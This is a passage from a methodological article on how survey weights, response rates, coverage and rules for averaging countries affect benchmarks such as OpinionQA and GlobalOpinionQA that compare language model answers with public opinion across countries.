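Lynn and Anghelescu capped extreme values of the design weight (dweight) in six of the 23 countries, at between four and six times the national average. This affected 78 respondents, 50 of them in Portugal. They then scaled the weights to average 1 in each country.

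The post-stratification weight, pspwght, adjusts dweight by raking to population totals. In most countries, one set of totals combines gender, three age groups and three levels of education, and a second set covers region. The totals come mainly from the European Union's Labour Force Survey. No respondent's pspwght can exceed 4. Because pspwght already includes dweight, multiplying the two would correct for household size twice.

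The survey generally describes pspwght as an adjustment for age, gender, education and region, but in Round 8 it didn't adjust for education in every country. Lynn and Anghelescu list no education totals for Switzerland, Great Britain, Ireland or Poland. If graduates in those countries were more willing to take part, the weights corrected for their overrepresentation only as far as age, gender and region predicted it. A Round 8 benchmark weighted with pspwght is therefore adjusted for education in Germany but not in Poland.

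The population-size weight, pweight, is the same for every respondent in a country:

$$\text{pweight} = \frac{\text{population aged 15 and over}}{10{,}000 \times \text{number of respondents}}.$$

Unlike the World Values Survey's PWGHT, it counts only people old enough to take part.

The last weight, anweight, is pspwght multiplied by pweight. The file has included it since Round 9, and users of earlier rounds have to calculate it themselves. The European Social Survey's official advice page, *Weighting*, recommends anweight for every type of analysis, as does Kaminska. In a single-country study, pweight is constant and cancels out, so anweight and pspwght give the same result.

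In Kaminska's analysis of Austrian data from Round 8, weighting lowers the share of people who never use the internet from 19.5% to 16.6% and raises the share who use it every day from 52.5% to 57.8%. The unweighted 19.5% is outside the 95% confidence interval for the weighted share, which runs from 14.6% to 18.8%.

### What anweight does to a European average

Germany and Iceland had the following figures in Round 8.

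| | Germany | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,852 | 880 |
| Population aged 15+ | 71 million | 0.3 million |
| pweight | 2.49 | 0.034 |

Under anweight, an average German respondent counts about 73 times as much as an average Icelandic one, and Germany as a whole counts about 237 times as much as Iceland. If 40% of Germans and 70% of Icelanders agreed with a statement, the pooled figure would be 40.1%. A model that reproduced German opinion perfectly and Icelandic opinion very badly would still score almost perfectly against that figure.

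This result is correct for the two countries' combined population, but it carries almost no information about Iceland. By Kish's formula, the population-size weights give the 3,732 interviews an effective sample size of about 2,876, only 24 more than the German interviews alone. The advice to use anweight by default suits questions about Europeans as a single population, but not questions about how well a model does in the average European country.

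None of the four weights treats countries equally. Although pspwght leaves out population size, it averages 1 in each country, so countries with more respondents count for more. Pooling with pspwght gives Germany 3.2 times Iceland's influence and puts the figure at 47%. To weight countries equally, which would put it at 55%, the researcher has to divide each respondent's pspwght by the total for that person's country. Language model evaluations that apply "the ESS weights" to pooled data can therefore weight countries quite differently.

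### Who does not respond

The survey's target response rate for face-to-face interviews is 70%, although its organisers accept that many countries are unlikely to reach it. Recent rates are often far lower.

| Sample | Frame | Method | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland, 2012 | Population register | Face to face | 51.7% |
| Austria, 2023 | Addresses | Face to face | 39.4% |
| Belgium, 2023–24 | Population register | Face to face | 32.2% |
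| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | Addresses | Face to face | 28% |
| United Kingdom, 2025–26 | Addresses | Web or paper | 39% |

The Austrian and Belgian rates come from the European Social Survey's *Country Documentation Report ESS11*. The British rates are interim figures for the end of January 2026, from *European Social Survey Round 12 Data collection update January 2026* (2026), a report by the funding agency, UKRI.

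At 46% of the Austrian addresses, the household refused before the interviewer could select anyone. The survey organisation then knows where the household is, but usually not the age or education of the person it would have interviewed. In Belgium, 880 of the 5,018 cases have no defined outcome, so the reasons for much of the nonresponse there are unknown.

Low response rates alone do not show that the results are biased, but post-stratification does not adjust for citizenship, religion, income or interest in politics. Suppose non-citizens make up 10% of a country's residents but 5% of its weighted sample, and their answers to a question differ from those of citizens by 20 percentage points. The national figure will be off by one percentage point. This error matters little for a national score, but a score for non-citizens as a group would depend on a small number of people who were unusually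 willing to respond.

### People and countries outside the sample

Sampling frames omit some people in the survey's target population. Population registers may miss recent or undocumented immigrants. The Swiss sample in 2012 included only people who spoke German, French or Italian, although the target population includes speakers of any language. In Round 8, the French sample excluded Corsica and the overseas regions, and the Portuguese sample excluded the Azores and Madeira. Lynn and Anghelescu removed these regions from the population totals used for post-stratification. The weighted samples therefore match only the parts of France and Portugal that the survey covered, and users cannot tell from pspwght that the other regions are missing.

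The set of countries also changes from round to round. According to the University of Latvia's *European Social Survey Round 11 Data Now Available* (2025), the complete Round 11 file covers 31 countries, including Ukraine for the first time since Round 6. North Macedonia, which appears in the country documentation for Round 10 (European Social Survey's *ESS10* (2023)), is absent. Russia's absence matters most for pooled results, because its 121 million people aged 15 or over gave it 1.7 times Germany's influence under anweight in Round 8. A pooled European figure could therefore change between Rounds 8 and 11 even if opinion in every country stayed the same.

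Releases of the same round can also differ. The first Round 11 file, from June 2024, covered 13 countries and included only design weights (European Social Survey, *Round 11 data now available*, 2024). The second covered 24 countries, and the Czech data were published separately because respondents there had filled in the questionnaire themselves (European Social Survey, *Second release of Round 11 data now available*). If a benchmark names only the round, readers can't tell which of these populations it used.

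### From interviewers to web and paper

The survey used only face-to-face interviews in its first nine rounds. During the COVID-19 pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in Round 10 switched to web and paper questionnaires, including Germany, Poland, Spain and Sweden. According to a note from the European Social Survey, the organisers dropped the Human Values Scale from this self-completion version to keep it short. The scale asks people how much they resemble someone with a given value, such as wanting to be rich or to help others. A benchmark that takes these questions from Round 10 therefore has no answers from those countries to compare with a model's, and weighting cannot replace the missing data.

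Round 11 went back to interviewers in nearly every country, but Round 12, which began in September 2025, starts a permanent move to self-completion. In *Delivering the European Social Survey's mixed-mode round*, a conference presentation, Hanson, Fitzgerald and Reece (2026) report that 28 of the 31 expected countries are dividing their samples between interviews and self-completion. Cyprus, Israel and Latvia are using self-completion alone, as all countries will from Round 13, in 2027–28. The organisers planned to release the first Round 12 data in November 2026 and the rest in April 2027.

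In the mixed countries, each half of the sample has to represent the whole nation and have an effective sample size of at least 800, or 430 in small countries. Random allocation should make the two halves alike at the start. If their results differ, either different people responded or people answered differently without an interviewer present. Weighting can help only with differences in who responded.

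Early evidence suggests that the switch from face-to-face interviews to self-completion affects who responds. Hanson and colleagues find that in many countries self-completion overrepresents highly educated people more than face-to-face interviews do, though offering a paper questionnaire reduces the imbalance. It also underrepresents non-citizens in many countries. The age mix may be more accurate than before, although young people are sometimes underrepresented. Hanson and colleagues caution that it is too early for firm conclusions. If the pattern holds, post-stratification can correct much of the education imbalance where the weights include education, though it makes estimates somewhat less precise. It will do much less to correct the underrepresentation of non-citizens.

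Self-completion also makes it harder to control who answers. Teams write to an address and ask the person with the next birthday to respond, but no interviewer is there to check who does. Under the European Social Survey specification, teams are to keep questionnaires that the wrong person seems to have completed and flag them in the data. The design weight for these respondents corrects for random selection within the household, even though they were not selected that way.

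The Round 12 rules for self-completion do not allow interviewers to help, which excludes people with low literacy or certain disabilities. From Round 13, interviewers may go through the questionnaire with people who could not otherwise take part. Hanson and colleagues guess that 2–3% of respondents might ask for this help.

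## OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA: weighted answers and counted answers

Two benchmarks from 2023, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, set a pattern for comparing language models with survey respondents. OpinionQA measures how closely a model's answers match those of people in the United States, and GlobalOpinionQA does the same for many countries. Both draw mostly on polls by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. OpinionQA's published formula weights respondents, while GlobalOpinionQA's only counts them. The data released with GlobalOpinionQA suggest that its formula is misleading for most of its questions. They also show that different countries answered different questions, a problem that respondent weights cannot fix.

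### OpinionQA

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, on topics from guns to trust in science. Each poll had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents from the American Trends Panel, a standing group of about 10,000 people who answer Pew's questions repeatedly for a small payment. Pew recruits them by writing to a random sample of addresses from the US Postal Service's list, and it reaches households without internet access by phone or lends them tablets.

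Each panel member starts with a base weight that reflects the probability of selection for the recruitment survey, according to Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research*. Further steps adjust for later sampling and for people who drop out or do not respond. Santurkar and colleagues use the resulting weights to calculate the share of people choosing option $a$ on question $q$:

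$$D(a, q) = \sum_h w_h \, \mathbf{1}[F(h,q) = a], \qquad \sum_h w_h = 1,$$

where $F(h,q)$ is the answer of respondent $h$. The result describes American adults, not the panel members who happened to take part. Santurkar and colleagues drop refusals before measuring the distance, so strictly it describes adults who would give an answer.

OpinionQA computes its alignment score from the Wasserstein distance. For each question with $N$ ordered options, it divides the distance by $N-1$, the largest possible distance, and subtracts the result from 1. It then averages over the questions.

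The OpinionQA study tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded. Each of the 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65, was closer in its opinions to the general population than any of the models. Models trained only on internet text were closest to people with lower incomes and moderate views. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people.

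The differences between groups were often small. The model text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals and 0.661 with very conservative people, but its scores with the highest and lowest income groups were 0.708 and 0.692, a gap of 0.016 that small errors in the human figures could erase. A group that makes up 2% of a poll with 2,524 respondents has about 50 members, so the standard error of a 50% share is around seven percentage points, and weighting reduces the precision further. Random error tends to increase the measured distance between a group's answers and the model's, so a small group can score slightly lower than a large one with identical opinions.

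### The formula in GlobalOpinionQA

OpinionQA covers only the United States, and Santurkar and colleagues called for global equivalents. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) introduced one, GlobalOpinionQA, a few months later. It was produced at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and Esin Durmus had also worked on OpinionQA. GlobalOpinionQA has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from wave 7 of the World Values Survey.

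For country $c$, Durmus and colleagues define the human share as

$$P_c(a, q) = \frac{n_{a,c,q}}{n_{c,q}},$$

where $n_{c,q}$ is the number of respondents in the country who answered question $q$ and $n_{a,c,q}$ is the number who chose option $a$. This is the OpinionQA formula with every weight equal. Taken literally, it describes the people interviewed, in whatever mix the interviewers found them.

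| | OpinionQA | GlobalOpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Human data | 15 polls of one American panel | Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey |
| Questions | 1,498 | 2,556 |
| Weights in the formula | Pew's participant weights | None |
| Population the formula describes | American adults | Each country's respondents |
| Distance | Wasserstein | Jensen-Shannon |
| Models tested | Nine | One |

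Durmus and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's own models, which was trained with human feedback and a set of written principles. When they asked it the questions without further instructions, its answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The researchers think this is probably because the training text and the human feedback were both mostly in English.

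Asking the model how someone from a particular country would answer moved its answers towards that country's, but often too far. About 31% of Russians consider sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer 0.8% of the time by default and 73.9% of the time when asked how a Russian would answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of speakers of these languages.

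Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that a national average hides a lot of variation within a country. They call the average a simplifying assumption and write that it is unclear what to do when people in a country disagree. Their method keeps some of the disagreement because it compares the model with the share of a country's respondents who chose each answer, not with a single typical answer. But it does not show who disagrees with whom, so a country where every town is evenly split looks the same as one where the north and the south hold opposite views.

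### Are the Pew shares really unweighted?

The description of Anthropic's released dataset, *llm_global_opinions*, defines each share as the percentage of a country's respondents who selected an option. This matches the formula, but the percentages could still be weighted.

The numbers provide better evidence. The first entry in *llm global opinions* asks whether Germany has too much influence in the European Union, too little, or about the right amount. The German shares are 0.1313, 0.3030, 0.5253 and 0.0404 (the last for people who gave no answer), which are 13, 30, 52 and 4 divided by 99. The Italian shares are 62, 3, 35 and 1 divided by 101. Counts from about a thousand interviews would rarely produce such fractions, but whole percentages do because rounding often makes them add up to 99 or 101, according to a note in Pew Research Center's *Spring 2024 Global Attitudes Survey* (2024).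 Anthropic's team therefore seems to have started with a table of rounded percentages and rescaled each row to add up to 1. The other Pew entries at the start of the file show the same pattern.

The table was probably Pew's own. Pew Research Center's *Germany and Merkel Receive High Marks Internationally* (2021) reports medians across seven EU countries of 35% for too much influence, 54% for about the right amount and 4% for too little. The released data contain Germany and seven other EU countries, and those seven have the same medians.

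In the notes for its 2014 survey, Pew states that the published totals represent the general population and instructs users to apply the weight variable in every analysis of that population (Pew Research Center). If the same holds for the other years, most of the answer shares GlobalOpinionQA takes from Pew already include Pew's weights, regardless of the benchmark's formula. Pew questions make up 86% of the benchmark. Critics who describe the whole benchmark as unweighted are probably wrong.

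The World Values Survey answers, by contrast, may be unweighted. Durmus and colleagues cite version 5.0 of the survey's pooled data file, which contains individual answers, so they would have had to apply the national weight themselves. If they followed their published formula, which does not include weights, they did not apply it. Their description of the survey also assumes that every country used probability sampling, but Guatemala did not.

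### Weighted but not national

Some Pew Research Center samples are not national, even after weighting. According to its methods page, Pew aims to represent all adults outside institutions in each country, usually with at least 1,000 interviews, but makes allowances for logistics and security. In the released data for a question on why working conditions have changed, 16 of the 44 samples are labelled "Non-national sample", including those for China, India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. No sample from the United States, Canada or western Europe has this label. The coverage gap is therefore largest in the countries where the benchmark is supposed to detect neglect by language models.

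The file lists these samples separately from the national ones, so a question can have one entry for "China" and another for "China (Non-national sample)". Durmus and colleagues do not say in their methods whether they merged such entries, kept them separate or dropped them. A low score for a non-national sample is evidence only about the part of the country that Pew could sample.

The treatment of people who give no answer also varies, sometimes within one question. One entry asks whether it is more important to be tough with China or to have a strong relationship with it. The Japanese shares are 45% and 47%, with 8% giving no answer. The Indian shares are 54.3% and 45.7%. These equal 44 and 37 divided by 81, so the compilers apparently removed the roughly 19% of Indians who gave no answer. The Indian figures therefore describe only adults with an opinion, while the Japanese figures describe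 all adults.

This choice can greatly affect the distance. When Ukrainians were asked about their confidence in the Hungarian prime minister Viktor Orbán, 67% gave no answer, and the released data include these non-answers. A model that always states an opinion would be far from Ukraine on this question, even if it perfectly matched the Ukrainians who gave one.

### Different questions in different countries

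Pew does not ask every question in every country. The question about German influence has answers from eight countries. Only Swedes rated Sweden's Moderate Party, only Russians judged how Vladimir Putin was handling civil society, and only Japanese respondents assessed their prime minister's response to the 2011 earthquake and tsunami.

Durmus and colleagues calculate a country's shares for a question only if at least one person there answered it. In the released data, a country that did not get the question is simply missing from the entry. Their formula for the final score is less clear:

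$$S_{mc} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{q=1}^{n} \text{Sim}\big(P_m(q), P_c(q)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the model, and the similarity is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The formula uses the same $n$ for every country, although a country's human shares are undefined for questions Pew did not ask there. The team most likely averaged over only the questions with answers from each country, but neither the formula nor the description of the data confirms this. If $n$ were instead always 2,556 and missing questions counted as zero, a country with answers to half of the questions could not score above 0.5.

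Averaging this way means that part of a country's score reflects its questionnaire. Suppose the similarity for country $c$ on question $q$ is $a_c + b_q$, where $a_c$ reflects how well the model matches the country and $b_q$ how easy the question is to match. The difference between countries A and B is then

$$S_A - S_B = (a_A - a_B) + (\bar b_A - \bar b_B),$$

where $\bar b_A$ and $\bar b_B$ are the average ease of the questions in each country. Only the first difference says anything about whom the model resembles. For example, imagine that a model has a similarity of 0.8 with both countries on 100 shared questions, and that B also answered 50 questions about its own politicians, on which the similarity is 0.5. Country A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.7, although the model matches both equally well wherever a comparison is possible.

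Drawing questions from two surveys makes the imbalance worse, because the World Values Survey's 2022 release does not include India, France, Italy, Spain or Poland. Scores for these five countries appear to be based only on Pew's questions, which are mostly about politics and foreign affairs. Scores for Canada and Australia also include answers about family, religion and trust.

Some entries combine answers to different questions. One asks whether overwhelming military force is the best way to defeat terrorism, or whether relying on it too much creates hatred and more terrorism. It has data for 19 countries, but only the figures for China, Greece, Hungary, India and Poland concern this choice. The American figures are about whether working with other countries can solve national problems. Those for the remaining 13 countries mix answers about international cooperation on the coronavirus with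 answers about foreign policy. Pew probably introduced all these pairs of statements with the same words, "Which statement comes closer to your own views", and the compilers merged them.

If Durmus and colleagues scored this entry in its released form, a model that chose only between the two statements about military force would have had zero similarity with the United States and the 13 mixed countries, whatever people there think about terrorism. The question about relations with China has a milder version of the fault, with the Philippine answers recorded under slightly different option labels from the other countries' answers. One faulty entry hardly changes an average over many hundreds of questions. The number of faulty entries is unknown, but anyone reusing the file should check for countries with zeros on the options that the question actually offers.

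The file also has no column for the survey year. Its questions run from before the 2003 invasion of Iraq to the coronavirus pandemic, and a country can appear twice in one entry with different samples. Two national shares for the same question may therefore come from surveys conducted years apart.

### Pew's weights in a 2026 study of Asia

*Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) returns to OpinionQA's explicit use of weights. It compares models with public opinion in 12 Asian countries and territories: India, Sri Lanka, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Vietnam, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The human answers come from three Pew surveys about religion and society, and all the analyses use Pew's weights to correct for the sample design and nonresponse.

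Shankar and colleagues tested GPT-4o-Mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and three smaller, downloadable models. Human translators put the questions into local languages, and the models answered in both those languages and English. To measure agreement, they used OpinionQA's Wasserstein-based score and the Jensen-Shannon and Hellinger distances. These two distances run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

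| | Other questions | Questions on religion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini, Wasserstein-based score | 95.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash, Wasserstein-based score | 94.6% | 89.9% |

Shankar and colleagues conclude that the models represent opinion well in general but consistently fail on religion, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. GPT-4o-Mini did almost equally well on religion and on other questions. Its Jensen-Shannon figure was 0.004 lower on religion and its Hellinger distance 0.008 higher. Gemini-2.5-Flash matched opinion slightly more closely on religion than on other questions, with the two measures lower by 0.018 and 0.019.

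Religion doesn't stand out in their more detailed breakdown either. GPT-4o-Mini scored lower on demographic questions, such as those about age and income (88.8%), than on religion, and Gemini-2.5-Flash scored slightly lower on miscellaneous non-religious questions (89.5%). Part of the five-point gap may come from the answer options, since the Wasserstein-based score depends on their number and order.

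Asking in the local language usually improved results on the Jensen-Shannon measure. For the model Gemma 3 in Sri Lanka, switching from English to Sinhala lowered the figure from 0.47 to 0.32. For Mistral in South Korea it fell from 0.53 to 0.48, and for Llama 3.2 in Taiwan from 0.88 to 0.81. The Hellinger distance barely changed.

The same table also gives Llama 3.2 a Wasserstein-based score of 0.95 in Taiwan, which is hard to reconcile with a Jensen-Shannon figure above 0.8. Distributions that overlap so little must differ by at least one step on the answer scale for most people. With four ordered options and a Jensen-Shannon figure of 0.88, the score could be at most about 0.74. The two numbers probably cover different questions, since the text reports the high scores for non-religious questions and the language comparison for religious ones. Which questions each number covers matters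 far more than whether the survey shares are weighted to readers who want to know how well Llama 3.2 represents people in Taiwan.

The weights make each national comparison more credible, but they do not determine which population the headline percentages represent. Shankar and colleagues do not explain how much each of the 12 places counts in those percentages. Later studies that combine national results into a single world figure also have to choose how much weight to give each country.

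Shankar and colleagues also do not name any regions or groups that Pew's interviewers missed. They call the samples nationally representative and describe the random selection of places and households. Pew publishes coverage limits in its methods for each country. A study of religion has special reason to repeat them, because religious minorities often live in particular regions, and weighting cannot supply the views of people in places that interviewers never reached.

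### What a recomputation would test

Someone could settle the remaining doubt about GlobalOpinionQA by calculating its human shares with and without weights and scoring the same model against both. For the World Values Survey questions, this means applying the national weight, W_WEIGHT. The published Pew tables are already weighted, so the unweighted shares for those questions would have to be calculated from the individual answers.

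The survey data alone would limit how much the scores could change. The Jensen-Shannon and Wasserstein distances both obey the triangle inequality, so for any model $m$,

$$\big| d(m, \hat p_{\text{weighted}}) - d(m, \hat p_{\text{unweighted}}) \big| \le d(\hat p_{\text{weighted}}, \hat p_{\text{unweighted}}).$$

For any model, weighting can change a country's score by at most the average of the right-hand side over that country's questions. The actual change would usually be smaller, because weighting moves the human shares towards the model's on some questions and away from them on others.

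Suppose weighting lowers the share of graduates in a national sample by eight percentage points, and graduates and other people differ by 20 points on a yes-or-no question. Weighting then moves the national share answering yes by 1.6 points. Near an even split, this changes the similarity by at most 0.014 on the Jensen-Shannon measure. The limit on the Wasserstein measure is 0.016, the same as the income gap for text-davinci-003 in OpinionQA. A shift of this size could reorder countries with similar scores, but it would not reverse a large gap between countries.

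Leaving answers unweighted might also bias the results in a consistent direction. Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to well-educated people. If other models lean the same way, a sample with too many graduates will make a model look closer to the country than it is. This could explain part of the apparent American advantage in GlobalOpinionQA, but only through the World Values Survey questions. Samples in other countries may overrepresent graduates even more, in which case weighting would increase that advantage.

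A useful recomputation would also repair the merged entries, then score each pair of countries only on the questions that respondents in both countries answered. Running it with and without weights would separate the effect of the respondents from the effect of the questionnaire, which could well be larger. Neither Durmus and colleagues nor Shankar and colleagues compare weighted and unweighted scores on the same data, and it is unclear whether anyone has published such a comparison for GlobalOpinionQA.

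## Averaging countries into a world opinion

GlobalOpinionQA scores a model against one country at a time. Later work also combines the countries into a single human average and treats it as a standard for models to meet. The weight given to each country in that average can change the result far more than the respondent weights within countries do.

### A comparison with 66 countries

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) compares eight models with people in the 66 countries and territories of wave 7 of the World Values Survey. It uses 144 of the survey's 259 questions, leaving out those that test knowledge, ask about personal experience or assume a nationality. The instructions asked each model to give a percentage for every answer option, based on "your understanding of how humans may respond". They named no country, so it is unclear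 which humans the percentages were supposed to describe.

Liu and colleagues use GlobalOpinionQA's unweighted formula to calculate the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer. If they applied the formula as written, the American figures overrepresent graduates. They measure alignment with OpinionQA's Wasserstein-based score.

GPT-5 had the highest mean score, 0.8621. OpenAI released it in August 2025, and researchers now test newer models. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), for example, tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on questions from the same survey.

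Scores varied more between countries than between the best models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.8972 with the United States and 0.8948 with Chile, but only 0.7881 with Myanmar and 0.7855 with Egypt. It did not score highly with China either. Liu and colleagues suspect that the large amount of English and Spanish text online explains much of this pattern. Asking in Chinese raised GPT-5's score with China from 0.8348 to 0.8601.

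No model can match the opinions of all 66 countries, because the countries disagree with one another. Liu and colleagues therefore hypothesize that models should ideally match the "average human opinion distribution". They score this average against each country as if it were a model. They call a model over-aligned with a country if it scores higher than the average does there, and under-aligned if it scores lower.

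By this test, DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did. It was over-aligned with some developed countries and under-aligned with most others, especially developing countries such as Myanmar, Egypt and Libya. It was even under-aligned with Chile, Slovakia and Mongolia, which were among its closest matches, because the average matched them more closely. Three of the eight models did not match any country better than the average did.

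The method makes some under-alignment almost inevitable. Let $c_k$ be the share that country $k$ has in the average $\bar p$, with all the shares adding up to 1. The Wasserstein distance $W$ then satisfies

$$W(\bar p, p_j) \le \sum_k c_k \, W(p_k, p_j)$$

for every country $j$, so the average is at least as close to a country as the countries that make it up typically are. With equal-country weights, it also comes near the best total score that any single set of answers could achieve. (On a yes-or-no question the best answer is the median of the national shares, and the mean is usually not far away.) A model can hardly beat the average in some countries without falling behind it in others. Under-alignment with many countries is therefore weak evidence of neglect. It is more informative to see which countries fall short, but that depends on how the researchers formed the average.

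### The missing formula

Liu and colleagues give a formula for each country's opinion but none for the average. Neither the conference version, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), nor their shorter Japanese paper, *大規模言語モデルと世界各国の価値観とのアライメント* (2026), defines it. The Japanese paper treats the average as one possible goal and drops the word "ideal". Readers have to look for the averaging rule in the team's released code.

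The mean score of 0.8621 weights every country equally, so it is reasonable to guess that the average opinion does too. The researchers may instead have pooled all the interviews or used the survey's population-size weight. They mention that some countries have no answers to some questions, so the average may cover different countries for different questions.

Besides the labels, the averaging rule affects which countries Liu and colleagues use to test whether models are closer to recent opinion than to older opinion. They include only countries where the model's score is within 0.02 of the average's score. For GPT-5 these were Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay. With a different average, the list could have been different. Liu and colleagues checked whether the scores were sensitive to the order of the answer options, the examples in the prompt and the distance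 measure, but report no check on the averaging rule.

### One question, three averages

Real sample sizes and population weights show how much the rule can matter. In the World Values Survey catalogue, each of the 3,036 respondents in China stands for 458,827 people. The World Values Survey entry for Egypt has 1,200 respondents who stand for 82,017 people each. There are 2,415 respondents at 34,095 each in the entry for Turkey, and 1,000 at 18,730 each in the entry for Chile. Suppose that 20% of people agree with some statement in China, 90% in Egypt, 70% in Turkey and 30% in Chile. (These four percentages are invented.)

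| Rule | China's share | Egypt's share | Turkey's share | Chile's share | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pooling of interviews | 39.7% | 15.7% | 31.6% | 13.1% | 48% |
| Equal-country weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 52.5% |
| Population-size weights | 87.5% | 6.2% | 5.2% | 1.2% | 27% |

A model that agrees 50% of the time is about two points from the first average, 2.5 from the second and 23 from the third, so its alignment score would be 0.98, 0.975 or 0.77, respectively.

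Raw pooling and equal weights give similar results here partly by luck, because China and Turkey both have large samples and shift the average in opposite directions. The survey's design also brings the two results closer, since the World Values Survey and Pew both interview roughly 1,000 people per country regardless of population, according to the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a research organisation.

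The next table shows the results of the test for over- and under-alignment on the same model. For each country, it gives the model's score minus the average's score.

| Average used | China | Egypt | Turkey | Chile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pooling | −0.019 | +0.019 | +0.019 | −0.019 |
| Equal-country weights | +0.025 | −0.025 | −0.025 | +0.025 |
| Population-size weights | −0.230 | +0.230 | +0.230 | −0.170 |

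Switching from raw pooling to equal weights reverses the result in all four countries, although the two averages differ by less than five points. With raw pooling, the model is within 0.02 of the average in every country, so all four would pass the filter for the comparison over time, whereas none would pass with equal weights. Over 144 questions, many such reversals would cancel out, but the result for a country whose opinions consistently differ from the rest would still depend on the averaging rule.

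The mean of a model's scores with each country is much less sensitive to how countries are weighted than a single score against their averaged opinion. The model's scores with the four countries are 0.70, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.80. Their mean is 0.73 when weighted by number of interviews, 0.725 when weighted equally and 0.70 when weighted by population. GPT-5's score of 0.8621 is also a mean of country scores. China and India would make up about 45% of a population-weighted mean over the 66 countries. Assuming GPT-5 scored the same with India as with China and the other countries kept their present average, weighting by population would lower its mean only to about 0.85.

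Averaging countries also tends to produce a flatter distribution of answers than the individual countries have. If everyone in one country strongly agrees and everyone in another strongly disagrees, the average is an even split that exists in neither. A model that spreads its answers over the options will look close to such a target. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) reports the same effect in a single country. Mongolia ranks second of the 66 in alignment with the model OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct because Mongolian opinion, as the survey records it, is nearly uniform across the options. This is a simpler explanation for Mongolia's high scores than the one from Liu and colleagues, who found them surprising and suggested that the models might have learned about the country indirectly from regional media.

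### Arguments for each rule

Equal-country weights suit the view that nations are cultural units, each with its own schools, laws and media. On this view, Uruguay's way of life counts as much as China's, and a model that fails Uruguayans has failed a whole society. Equal weights also prevent the largest countries from deciding the result and limit the effect of any one bad sample. A five-point error in the Chinese data moves an equal-weighted average of 66 countries by less than 0.1 points, but a population-weighted one by about 1.1.

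The weakness of this rule is that its result depends on where borders run and which places took part. Liu and colleagues list Great Britain and Northern Ireland separately, as well as China, Hong Kong and Macau. Andorra, with fewer than 100,000 people, counts as much as India. In the four-country example, splitting Egypt into two countries with the same opinions would raise the average from 52.5% to 60%. The unit need not be a country. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* divides its data into 13 combinations of language and country, three of them Arabic-speaking and one Indian. A plain average would give the Arabic-speaking countries together three times India's influence.

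Weighting countries by population counts every person equally, whether Chilean or Egyptian, so the average does not depend on where borders are drawn. A claim that a model reflects "human opinion", or the views of most people, requires this weighting.

A model can do very well by this standard and still fail most countries. In the example, a model that agrees 27% of the time matches the combined population perfectly but is 63 points away from Egypt. Dropping most of the world's countries from the calculation would have little effect on the result. Someone who wants one model to serve many societies may therefore prefer to weight countries equally, even while accepting that all people matter equally. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026), a study with European data, uses post-stratification weights but does not weight countries by population size.

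Raw pooling's only advantage is convenience. Because it counts every interview equally, it would be the most precise method if opinion were the same everywhere, but then there would be no reason to compare countries. With real samples, each country's weight depends on its fieldwork budget. *ACE-Align* (2026), a paper on training models to reflect cultural values, lists 2,609 wave 7 respondents from Great Britain and 1,692 from India. Pooling them gives Great Britain about one and a half times India's influence, which weights neither the two countries nor their inhabitants equally.

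### Do values differ more within nations or between them?

The case for weighting countries equally depends on nations having distinct values, which is disputed. Social scientists such as Geert Hofstede, Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel have long compared nations by their average values. Critics reply that people within a country differ from one another more than national averages do, so nationality is a poor guide to any one person's values.

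The critics' observation holds even when countries differ widely. In the example, agreement runs from 20% in China to 90% in Egypt. If the four countries count equally, the variance of individual answers is $0.525 \times 0.475 \approx 0.249$. The variance of the national shares is about 0.082, so only a third of the variation lies between countries and the rest within them. If the shares were 40%, 45%, 55% and 60%, just 2.5% would lie between countries.

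Both sides can therefore be right, because most variation can be within countries even if Egypt and China differ by 70 points. A large spread within countries is a good reason to score models against groups of people as well as national averages, but it does not determine how much weight each country should get.

For that choice, what matters is whether large countries hold different opinions from small ones. Let $s_k$ be country $k$'s population divided by the average population of the countries in the data. Then

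$$\hat p_{\text{population}} - \hat p_{\text{equal}} = \operatorname{Cov}(s_k, \hat p_k),$$

which is the same identity as for respondent weights, with countries in place of people. If opinion is unrelated to population size, the two rules give the same answer however much countries differ. In the full data set, the covariance depends mostly on China and India, whose combined share is 3% under equal weights and about 45% under population weights. If agreement in those two countries is 20 points below agreement elsewhere, and similar across the rest, switching from equal to population weights lowers the world figure by about eight points.

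### Groups that cross borders

Researchers have to choose country weights whenever they form a group from several countries, even if they never mention a world average. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of making a small model, Phi-3, answer like members of ten groups, including women, Germans, Latin Americans and liberals. One method describes the group in the prompt. The other, OpinionGPT, trains a version of the model for each group on posts from a Reddit forum for that group.

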